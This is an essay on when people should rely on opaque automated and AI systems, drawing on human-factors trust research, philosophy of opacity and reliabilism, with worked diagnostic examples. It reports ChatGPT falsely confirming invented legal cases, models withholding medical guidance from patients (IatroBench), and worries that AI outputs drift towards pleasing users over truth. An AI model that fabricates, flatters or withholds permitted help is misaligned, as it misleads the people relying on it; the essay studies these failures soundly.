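# Appropriate reliance on automated and AI systems that users cannot inspect

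## Reliance, opacity and the two questions about dependence

Appropriate reliance means acting on a machine's output when doing so serves one's goals, and not otherwise. This is difficult because most users cannot inspect the machine. A pilot does not recompute the autopilot's corrections, and a doctor may not know why a program marked one patch of a scan and not another. The subject developed in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies people working with machines, and many of its early cases came from cockpits, ships and factories. Philosophers came to it by asking what justifies believing a source one cannot check. Both groups now face the same problem with AI models, which advise people and carry out work for them.

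People rely on automation both too much and too little, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits these could have brought. A general warning against machines might have helped the crew but would have made matters worse in the mills.

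### Use, reliance, dependence and trust

A person relies on a system when she acts on its output in a way that would go wrong if the system failed. A commuter who runs a route planner on a road she has driven for ten years uses it without relying on it, because she would still get home if the screen froze. She does rely on it when she follows its directions through a strange city at night. This fits the philosopher Richard Holton's account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, in which relying on something happening means planning around the supposition that it will. Such planning does not require certainty, so a person can rely on a system and doubt it at the same time. Reliance also comes in degrees. The driver may follow the planner at most junctions and check the road signs at a few.

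Dependence is reliance that would be disruptive to end. Suppose a delivery company uses an automated route planner, has thrown out its paper maps and has hired drivers who do not know the city. It cannot suddenly stop using the planner without missing deliveries, however good or bad the planner is and whatever the drivers think of it. This dependence can build up through a series of small, sensible savings without anyone choosing it.

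Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They draw on a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can prevent trust from leading to it. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

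People can also rely heavily on a system they trust little. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations (fluent but false statements), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, and relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more. The paper attributes trust to judgements about knowledge and competence, and reliance in large part to social factors. Interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that it exists and that lowering someone's trust in a system may not change how much they rely on it.

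Many philosophers mean something richer by trust. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. On that view, hardly anyone trusts a route planner. Most philosophers also treat trust as reliance plus something else, which would make Lee and See's operator, who trusts without relying, a contradiction in terms. The two literatures use the same word for different things, but both allow for reliance without trust, which is the combination to watch for in people who use systems they say they doubt.

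### What makes a system opaque

The most cited account of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* quotes his 2009 definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, all the steps she would need to justify the output). It is essentially opaque to her if she could never know them all, given the kind of creature she is. Humphreys considered most computer simulations essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

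Whether a running process is opaque depends on the person and the time. A student who cannot follow a program in October may follow it by spring. Because one unknown step is enough to make a process opaque, a strict reading of the definition makes a pocket calculator opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, which seems too broad. San Pedro therefore treats opacity as a matter of degree. The same process can be less opaque to one person than to another, or to the same person later on, and essential opacity sets the minimum that a given person cannot get below.

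For someone who has to act on a system's output, opacity depends on whether she can follow or check the steps in the time she has. The same system is more opaque to a radiologist when she has forty scans to read before lunch than when she has one scan and a free afternoon.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its methods secret, the user may lack the technical knowledge to understand what the company does publish, or the system may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result. Disclosure helps with secrecy, and training or a hired expert helps with ignorance, but neither does much about scale and complexity. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this third source as a variant of Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity, and sensibly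 adds that policy should depend on where the opacity comes from.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts in Humphreys's line attribute opacity to a limitation of the person, whether her skills, her failure to follow good practice, or her nature. Alvarado argues that some opacity in computer simulation and machine learning does not arise from such limitations. If that is right, describing every case as a shortfall in the user will sometimes direct the remedy at the user when the cause lies elsewhere.

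It makes no sense to call a system opaque without saying to whom. When a route planner sends a driver on a strange detour, it is opaque to her because she has no way to find out why. It is much less opaque to the company that made it, where an engineer may be able to open the logs and find the stretch of road with the wrong speed limit.

Current AI models are opaque to both their users and their developers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to the survey, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have extracted features that humans can interpret, traced some of the circuits that carry out particular tasks, and changed a model's behaviour by intervening on its parts. But the methods do not fully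 explain many behaviours and are hard to scale to the most capable models.

Researchers often study a simpler proxy that reproduces the original network's internal activity. But two networks can produce the same output through different internal computations, so failing to find a mechanism for deception in the proxy does not show that the original has none.

Secrecy is a further source of opacity. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international expert report of that name, the companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. An ordinary user may therefore face all of Burrell's sources at once, while the developer faces mainly scale.

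### Misuse, disuse and abuse

That a system is opaque does not settle whether relying on it is a mistake, and people also go wrong with tools they understand perfectly well. For the ways of going wrong, researchers still use a vocabulary from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Use, in their sense, is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by a human operator. Misuse is over-reliance, which can show up as a failure to monitor the system or as a biased decision. (In debates on AI policy "misuse" tends to mean deliberate harm, such as help with a cyberattack. Parasuraman and Riley's misuser means no harm to anyone.)

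Disuse is neglect or under-use, and Parasuraman and Riley trace it most often to false alarms. Designers set an alarm's threshold by trading missed faults against false alarms, but they often forget to consider how rare the fault is. If, for example, a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 5% of fault-free checks, then 10,000 checks will produce 10 genuine alarms and about 500 false ones. Only about one alarm in fifty is genuine. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding reasonably to her experience, but she will also ignore it when a fault is real.

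Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic aid, halve the time allowed per scan because of it, and reprimand a radiologist who passes a wrong result. She did rely on the aid too much, but the hospital created the conditions that led her to do so. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a count of operators' errors may reflect the design of their work more than the operators themselves.

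### Two questions with separate answers

All of these terms concern performance. They address whether reliance serves the task, as when the ship stays on course and someone notices the fault. A second question is whether the person who relies on the system still governs herself, which means deciding by her own values and keeping the abilities she needs to do so.

Discussions of AI risk often treat the two questions as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the judgements of 272 experts, has a single category for "overreliance and unsafe use" that includes harm from inappropriate use in a medical emergency, emotional dependence and compromised autonomy. One expert describes the danger as a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgement. Although the category may be useful for ranking risks, it combines problems that need different remedies.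 A more accurate model would give fewer people bad advice in an emergency, but it would not stop the erosion and might speed it up by giving people less reason to think for themselves.

Suppose a woman asks an AI model what to eat, which messages to answer and whether to leave her job. The advice is good, and by most outward measures her life improves. But she no longer compares the advice with what she wants, could not say why she took the new job, and would have stayed in the old one if the model had advised it. Her reliance serves the tasks she uses the model for, but it is much less clear that she still runs her life.

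Suppose a walker has an old route planner that is wrong about footpaths on every third outing. He knows this, so he carries a paper map, treats the suggested route as optional, and turns the planner off when it annoys him. Relying on it serves the task badly, because it wastes his time and sometimes leads him into a wet field, but he still makes every decision along the way.

The two questions seem to be one if all of the woman's goals count. Lee and See define trust in terms of a person's goals, so if she wants to run her own life, a system that takes over her decisions has failed her on the first question too. But an experiment that scores only right and wrong answers will not detect that loss, and neither will a company that measures customer satisfaction. Keeping the questions separate helps prevent data about one from being used to answer the other.

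A more awkward objection from the opposite side is that the woman chose to hand over her decisions, so she may still govern herself. Nobody thinks people lose their autonomy when they hand their savings to a fund manager. Whether she governs herself depends largely on whether she would notice if the advice stopped fitting her values, and whether she could then stop following it. Dependence affects whether she could stop, but it does not by itself settle whether she governs herself. A patient with a pacemaker depends on a device that he cannot inspect or do without, and it leaves him freer to live as he chooses.

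### Four cases

A route planner is the simplest case. The driver sets a clear goal, and many errors come to light within minutes, at a closed bridge or a dead end. Anyone who can read a map can easily check the route. Some navigation errors take longer to discover, as when the Royal Majesty drifted off course for a day.

The user of a diagnostic aid is an expert who could do the task herself, and the harm from a mistake falls on the patient. A missed tumour may stay hidden for months, so she gets little feedback on which of the program's marks she was right to accept. Using the aid may also change her own skill. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites a finding that clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. If lost practice explains the drop,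 the aid made clinicians more dependent on it even while it helped them.

An AI model that gives personal advice differs from both because there may be no single correct answer to score it against. A researcher cannot look up whether someone should forgive a brother. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gathers earlier findings that make this worrying: AI advice can influence people's moral judgements even when it is inconsistent, people may accept it despite reservations about the system, and agreeing with its conclusion can reduce their scrutiny of its reasoning. Other evidence suggests that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. The question about self-government matters more here, because a person's values are part of what makes an answer right for her.

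The last case is a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs on the user's computer and pauses for her approval before certain steps, such as deleting files or installing software. She has formal control over these steps, but she may face dozens of requests in an afternoon, some for commands she cannot read, and approving a command takes less effort than finding out what it does. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with safety-critical engineering, warns that a record of human acceptance does not by itself show that the accepted work is correct. A log with two hundred approvals and no refusals could come from a careful programmer with a good agent, or from someone who stopped reading after the tenth request.

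## When relying on a system without understanding it is justified

A programmer who approves an agent's commands without being able to read them may still be acting reasonably if she has good grounds to think that nearly all of them are sound. The usual defence of such reliance has three premises: people rightly rely on experts, drugs and instruments they do not understand; evidence that a source is reliable justifies this reliance, even without insight into how the source works; and such evidence can be available for an opaque system. If these premises are true, opacity alone is no reason to refuse a system's output, and the decision to rely on it should depend on the quality of the evidence.

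### Depending on experts

The best-known defence of relying on people one cannot check is the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

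Suppose a doctor has evidence that a lump is harmless. Her patient has none, but he knows that she trained for years and ran the tests, so he has good reasons to believe that she has good reasons for her view. Hardwig argues that this gives him a good reason to believe that the lump is harmless, though an unusual one. His evidence shows that the doctor knows what she is talking about, but it is not evidence about the lump. The case for the lump being harmless gets no stronger when he finds out what she knows.

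Hardwig thinks the patient's belief is rational even if the patient could never carry out the tests, assess the results or understand them. Otherwise people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person would hold the evidence for a smaller share of what was known. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the report.

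The same point applies to medical treatments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. London also warns against preferring a good explanation to a good test, because medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. In a well-known case, doctors gave patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The treatment made sense because such heartbeats predict sudden death, but a large American trial in the late 1980s found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. London concludes that insisting on systems doctors can interpret could harm patients if those systems are less accurate. He recommends that regulators and hospitals ask for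 careful testing of a system for a specific use.

Unlike a machine, a doctor can be questioned by a patient and has something to lose by being careless. On Hardwig's account, questioning has limited value. It exposes the more obvious quacks, and a layman may also think of a serious objection, but only someone with the expertise can judge whether the objection succeeds. He can ask other experts about the first, but then he depends on them too. Without their help, he can still refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

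Users can question a chatbot as they would a human expert, but its answers give them less reason to trust it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses Mata v. Avianca, an American court case in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were. The court then sanctioned the lawyers and their firm. A doctor who invented a study and, when asked again, insisted it was real would be risking her career, so patients have some reason to believe a doctor who confirms that a study exists.

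A reliabilist, who holds that reliability is what justifies belief, can reply that accountability matters here only because it makes a source more reliable. People can't question a thermometer, but they trust the factory that calibrated it, and a manufacturer that has to pay for defects is under some of the same pressure as the doctor. This seems right about belief, but it leaves open who owes the patient an explanation and redress when something goes wrong.

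Hardwig's own argument raises a harder problem, because he says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who possesses the evidence. When a neural network marks a patch of a scan as malignant, there may be no such person. The radiologist did not compute the result, and the developers cannot follow the computation. They may have good evidence about how often the network's marks are correct, but that is evidence about the network, not about this patch. The Crooked Timber blog essay *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* points out that human minds are often opaque to one another, and sometimes to themselves. That makes the network less unusual, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Justifying reliance on the network therefore requires an account of justification in which a record of reliability is enough.

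### Reliability in place of insight

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give an account of when it is justified to rely on computer simulations without understanding them. They start from Humphreys's definition of opacity and say that knowing the steps of a process involves having access to each step and being able to check it. A programmer who understands the hardware down to its logic circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". A climate simulation has far too many steps for that. If justified belief required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most of what their computers produce.

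Durán and Formanek justify relying on computer simulations with process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and is still there tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, which is less likely if an unreliable machine made today's cup by luck. Similarly, a person who believes a result because a simulation produced it is justified, even without following the simulation's steps, if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

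The standard form of the theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, so a doctor who picked a good diagnostic program at random would be justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive, partly because it gives scientists no reason to test their simulations as they do. They add that anyone who calls a testing procedure reliable must be able to give reasons, and that the procedure must in fact be reliable. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that starts from a random arrangement of people if the random number generator is faulty. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

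They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world, with the intended use in mind.
- Robustness analysis, which looks at whether models built in different ways give the same result. One example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represents individual people while the other represents movement between populations.
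- The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge.

They rank verification and validation high because these depend on mathematics, and expert knowledge low because it can be idiosyncratic. They do not offer a way to measure how much each source contributes.

Durán and Formanek expect much of this to carry over to other uses of computers if suitable methods exist. Some of the methods are weaker for trained neural networks. A simulation of airflow starts from equations, and an engineer can verify that the code solves them. Nobody has equations for what a tumour looks like, so engineers can verify the code that runs a tumour-detecting network but have no specification against which to verify what it has learned. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence, because three networks trained on scans from the same hospitals may all have learned the same mistake. Reliance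 on such networks therefore has to rest mostly on validation and their track record.

The chain of checks can also fail in practice. Karnatak and colleagues' IatroBench benchmark tests whether AI models cause harm by withholding medical help, using 3,600 responses from six models to 60 clinical scenarios. A language model used as a judge found no such harm in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful. Agreement between the two was close to chance (a kappa of 0.045, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who used only the automated judge would have thousands of ratings but would badly misjudge how safe the refusals were. An opaque system's outputs are therefore evidence of its reliability only to someone who has a sound way of scoring them.

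### From an average to one patient

A user deciding whether to rely on a system in one case has to judge from a success rate that describes a class of cases. The case belongs to many classes, often with different success rates, and the statistics alone do not determine which to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Karnatak and colleagues raise a version of it when they note that a source can be reliable on average but fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case.

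Suppose a diagnostic aid is correct for 95% of patients overall but for only 60% of those in one subgroup. If 100 of 1,000 patients belong to that subgroup, the aid is correct for 60 of them and for 890 of the other 900, or about 99%. A radiologist who knows only the overall figure cannot tell from it that the aid is much less accurate for some patients, or whether the patient in front of her is one of them.

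If the patient comes from the same population as the people in the test and knows nothing else relevant, she can reasonably be 95% confident in the result. Her confidence reflects the information she has. In this example, the aid is not correct 95% of the time for any group.

Now suppose she learns that the patient belongs to the subgroup, but has no accuracy figure for it. She can calculate the worst case by assuming that all the errors fall in that subgroup. If the overall error rate is *e* and the subgroup makes up a share *s* of the patients tested, accuracy in the subgroup is at least 1 − *e*/*s*, or zero if that number is negative. With an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 90% for a group that makes up half of the patients, 50% for a group of 10%, and zero for any group of 5% or less. The people who have the disease are often a group of that size. If 5% of patients are ill, a program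 that declares everyone healthy misses every case but is still 95% accurate overall.

If she learns the 60% figure, she no longer has good reason for her earlier confidence and should go by the new number. Her next step then depends on how well she would do without the aid. Suppose that, unaided, she is right 85% of the time in both groups.

| Policy | Right in the subgroup (100 patients) | Right among the others (900 patients) | Total right |
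|---|---|---|---|
| She always decides alone | 85 | 765 | 850 |
| She always follows the aid | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| She follows the aid except in the subgroup | 85 | 890 | 975 |

The clinician can be justified in following the aid when she has only the overall figures, because it gives 100 more patients a correct result than she would alone. But her reliance can still leave one group of patients much worse off. Within the subgroup, 25 more patients get a wrong result than if she worked alone, and neither she nor they have any way of knowing this.

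The reliabilist will say that she needs statistics broken down by subgroup, but still does not need to know how the aid works. This is a good reply to the example but a weaker general solution, because a patient belongs to indefinitely many groups, defined by age, sex, scanner, hospital and their combinations, and narrower groups have fewer test cases. If the aid is right for 60 of 100 patients in a sample, its true accuracy in that group plausibly lies between about 50% and 70%. If it is right for 6 out of 10, the range is roughly 26% to 88%.

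Testers have to choose which groups to examine, and some understanding of the mechanism helps them choose. An engineer who learns that a skin cancer program depends on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it will know to test it on darker skin. In a study of résumé screening that Karnatak and colleagues summarise, Wilson and Caliskan suspected that names might matter, so they changed only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the comparisons by race, a pattern that a single accuracy score would not have shown.

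It is roughly true that a system's reliability, rather than insight into how it works, justifies relying on it when the person relying on it is a user, who can act on good statistics alone, but this is less true of the people who produce those statistics.

### When the test no longer matches the use

Even detailed figures hold only for the conditions of the test. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or its patients may be older than those in the trial. Durán and Formanek cite an account of validation that includes extending the test results to the conditions of intended use, then checking whether the estimated accuracy is good enough for that use. For a reliabilist, reliability is relative to conditions, so someone who uses a program outside the conditions it was validated for loses her justification for relying on it.

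Relying on a system because it has been tested works best when its intended use is narrow. People use a general AI model for tax questions, poems and advice about chest pain, and no developer can test it on everything they will ask. The wording of a question can also matter. In 22 scenarios, IatroBench presented the same clinical facts either as a patient's question or as a physician's consultation. Across the five models compared, the physician's version drew more complete guidance. So even if doctors find a model's advice excellent, patients may get less complete advice from it.

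The system itself may also change. Goldman's espresso drinker can count on tomorrow's cup only if the same machine is still there. The provider of an online AI model can replace it overnight without changing its name or interface, and past good answers are then much weaker evidence that new ones will be good. On the standard theory, a user's beliefs stop being justified as soon as the new version is unreliable, whether or not she notices. Durán and Formanek would have researchers recheck their sources of reliability as these change, which is sensible but requires knowing that a change has happened. A hospital can keep a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses, run the program on them every month, and require the provider to announce updates. A large drop in accuracy would show up quickly, though a drop confined to a group with only two or three scans in the set might not. A person who asks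 a chatbot about her medication has no such set, and in practice depends on the provider to test each version.

Human experts change too, as when a surgeon's eyesight fails, but they usually change slowly and their colleagues may notice. The difference is one of degree, but it is large for users of online models.

The last worry is that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. People catch many errors by asking whether an answer looks right, a check they have learned largely from other people's mistakes. Someone who knows little law will usually write a clumsy legal citation, but the cases ChatGPT invented in Mata v. Avianca had plausible names, quotations and summaries. Karnatak and colleagues point to research on what they call the jagged frontier of AI capability, where models do very well on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on similar ones. A human adviser's competence at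 one task is fair evidence of competence at the next, but a model's is weaker evidence. The model's output may also give no sign of where its competence ends, which bears on the user's autonomy too.

A reliabilist can reply that judging an answer by whether it looks right is itself a method with a success rate, and that when this method fails for machines, users should replace it with one that works, such as looking up the citation. Errors unlike the user's own can also be easier to catch by comparing answers. Suppose a radiologist and a program each misjudge 10% of scans. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of scans, so comparing their answers catches most mistakes, whereas it catches none if they make the same errors. But comparison helps only a user who reaches her own answer first. Someone who reads the program's answer and asks whether it seems plausible is using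 the check that machine errors are most likely to pass.

### Proposed conditions for generative AI

Karnatak and colleagues think that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for warranted reliance on generative AI. They focus on professional settings such as medicine, law and hiring, where people use a model's claims in their own reasoning. In their view, an assessment has to examine the relation between a particular user and a particular output. A user might accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence or because the interface made accepting it easy, and counting correct acceptances cannot distinguish the two cases.

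They set three conditions on top of accuracy. One is epistemic humility, which requires the system to indicate the limits of its competence, tell the user what to do about them, and keep doing both when she pushes back. ChatGPT failed this condition when it confirmed the invented cases, and a better first answer would not have fixed that failure. They also cite MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark on which models with high scores on standard medical questions did not reliably detect when the correct answer was missing from the options.

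Epistemic access means that the user can inspect what a claim rests on, question it and contest it. Citations do not guarantee this. In a test of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources, the tools produced hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly find out that a case does not exist, but she may have to do much of the research herself to find out that a real case has been misapplied.

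The remaining condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, the unfair discounting of what some people know or say. A system meets this condition if it does not give people less credit because of signs of their identity, and if it treats questions from users without professional status as deserving an answer. The résumé models fail the first requirement, and the IatroBench models seem to fail the second, since they gave less help to patients than to physicians with the same facts.

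On this account, each condition is necessary, and a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. Reliabilists have some reason to resist this demanding claim. A diagnostic aid might display only "malignant" or "benign" but come with excellent accuracy figures for every relevant subgroup. It gives no signal of its limits and offers nothing to inspect, yet a radiologist who has the figures knows when to rely on it, much as a doctor knows when to prescribe lithium. Here, documents outside the system substitute for humility and access. The conditions are more convincing for open-ended models, because nobody can compile such figures for them in advance and the user needs help with the particular answer on her screen.

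That help can also mislead. Karnatak and colleagues call it "misinformed deference" when a user pays careful attention to signs of reliability that are themselves unreliable. They cite evidence that models tend to express near certainty in words whether or not their answers are correct. Users can also misread honest signals. An AI system for policy research at first declined to answer between 40% and 70% of questions because it had only about 50 reports to draw on, and users took this to mean the system was not very capable. After the collection had grown to more than 4,000 reports and refusals had fallen below 10%, users could read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

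The framework is presented as a set of principles, not a measuring instrument, and does not specify how much humility or access is enough in a given setting. The cases show that each failure occurs and can do harm, but they do not rule out warranted reliance when one of the conditions is missing.

### The Horvitz and West editorial

In June 2026, *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warning that AI is becoming harder to understand. *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the trends that worry them. AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems in ways that people cannot follow. They also interact with one another in large groups, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning.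 They are also learning so much about human behaviour that AI may come to model people better than people understand AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* lists fear, uncertainty and the need to belong among the things these systems can model.

Reliabilists could accept most of this. If a model's outputs pass good tests, it need not matter that another AI system designed the model. But good tests depend on knowing where to look for failures, which will be harder if testers understand less and less about the systems they test.

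Horvitz and West warn in their editorial, according to 刘's summary, that outputs may increasingly match what people expect instead of what is true, while people's curiosity and scepticism fade. Much of an ordinary user's evidence that a model is reliable is her own sense that its past answers were good. If the model has become skilled at producing answers that strike her as good, that sense is weak evidence that they were correct. The track record she sees would look much the same whether the model was accurate or merely agreeable. Only checks that do not depend on her impression, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a citation she has looked up, could distinguish the two.

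Horvitz and West conclude that monitoring what AI systems do is not enough. They also want people to see how the systems reshape human goals and judgements, and to keep both the ability and the will to question, audit and steer them. Their editorial offers a warning and a recommendation, but does not measure how far any of these trends has gone. The recommendation goes beyond what reliabilism requires. A patient can take lithium for decades with no wish to question how it works, and that lack of questioning does her no harm, because the drug does not adapt to what she wants to hear.

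## Trust in automation and its calibration

Even when a hospital has good evidence about a diagnostic program, the radiologists who use it may trust it far more or far less than the evidence supports. Their trust matters because they don't have time to review the evidence for each scan. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation and have no procedure to follow, much as a manager must trust staff she cannot watch all day.

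Lee and See view trust as an attitude. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See worry that a researcher who measures willingness cannot tell how much of it comes from trust, because an operator's willingness to hand over a task also depends on her workload and her confidence in her own skill.

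### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In Lee and See's terms, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse.

Resolution is how much a user's trust changes when the system's capability changes. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small changes in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or times. A driver's trust in her route planner has high functional specificity if she trusts its motorway routes but doubts its footpath routes, and high temporal specificity if she doubts it only while the satellite signal is weak. Trust can be specific to each function and still have poor resolution. For example, she might judge every function separately but estimate that each is between 80% and 85%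 accurate, when their real accuracy ranges from 50% to 99%.

Comparing trust, which is an attitude, with a system's capability requires a common scale, and the accuracy a user expects is a workable measure of trust. Suppose a system is right on 99% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. In a batch of 500 easy and 200 hard cases, it gets 495 + 100 = 595 right, or 85%. A user who expects 85% accuracy is perfectly calibrated for the system as a whole. But if she expects 85% on both kinds of case, her trust is 14 points too low on the easy cases and 35 points too high on the hard ones. These errors cancel over the batch (500 × 14 = 200 × 35).

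The loss in accuracy depends on how well she does alone. Say she is right on 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and knows it. Lee and See report that operators tend to choose manual control when they are confident in themselves and distrust the system, and the automation when the reverse is true. If she follows that pattern strictly, she will do the easy cases herself, because her 90% beats the system's 85%, and follow the system on the hard ones, because its 85% beats her 70%. Both choices are wrong, because the system does better than she does on easy cases and worse on hard ones.

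| How she works | Easy cases right (of 500) | Hard cases right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on every case | 450 | 140 | 590 |
| Follows the system on every case | 495 | 100 | 595 |
| Compares herself with a flat 85% | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Follows the system on easy cases only | 495 | 140 | 635 |

Her average is accurate, but she does worse than if she had always followed the system or always ignored it. Learning to trust it either more or less in general would not get her to 635, because any single level of trust produces one of the other three totals. She has to know which cases are hard for the system, and these may not be the ones she finds hard.

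### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identify three grounds on which people trust automation. Performance is what the system does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is applying it as they intended. In trust between people, the corresponding grounds are ability, integrity and benevolence.

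Opacity damages trust in performance least, because an operator can count successes without knowing what produced them. But she can count only the results she can check, and with some automation, only people already relying on it can see how well it performs. A pilot can ignore a display that highlights possible targets and still see how often it is right, but an operator who controls a pump by hand learns nothing about how well the automatic controller would have done. A record of results also tends to supply an average, which is all the user with 700 cases had.

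Trust in a system's process suffers most when users cannot inspect it. Lee and See expect operators to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of meeting the operators' goals. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust whose first stage is an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. Yet people do trust systems they cannot follow, and they seem to rely partly on appearance instead. In a survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its speed of response, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. None of these features is obviously connected with accuracy. A chatbot's fluent prose may well increase trust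 in the same way.

Purpose is a less natural basis for trust in machines, because machines have no intentions. Lee and See argue that a designed system reflects the intentions of its designers. This is reasonable for a pump controller but less so for current AI models, where a statement of purpose describes what the developers wanted, which may not be what they got. People still often base their initial trust on purpose. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had a high level of faith in it before they had seen it do much. Trust between romantic partners tends to develop in the opposite order, from predictability to faith.

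Trust in a system can rest on its performance, its mechanism, and its designers' intent. When operators can inspect the system, these grounds support each other. Operators watch it perform, work out the mechanism, and infer from the mechanism what the designers intended. When operators cannot inspect the system, they cannot work out the mechanism or use it to infer intent. Trust that rests on a single ground tends to be volatile, so an operator who relies only on a system's good record may abandon it after one bad week.

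For this reason Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, which helps people match their trust to its capabilities. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system is sometimes the better choice. In the example of the 700 cases, suppose a simpler system is right on only 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, but lets the user see which cases are hard for it so that she can decide those herself. Her total would be 475 + 140 = 615, compared with 550 when she uses the more accurate system. A large enough loss of accuracy would reverse this result, so the example does not show that simpler systems are usually better.

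### Disposition, situation and experience

Two radiologists may trust the same program differently, even if it has the same track record with both. A model that Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015 helps to explain why. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) summarises the model's three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation, and Zhang, writing on self-driving vehicles, lists culture, age and gender among the influences on it. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as risk and time pressure. Learned trust comes from experience with the system's performance. A nurse who is generally wary of new machines may still rely on one during a short-staffed night, and may form a settled opinion of it after months of use.

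People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, when the system's reliability was constant. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This is only one result, but it suggests that hiring sceptics to monitor automation could be a mistake.

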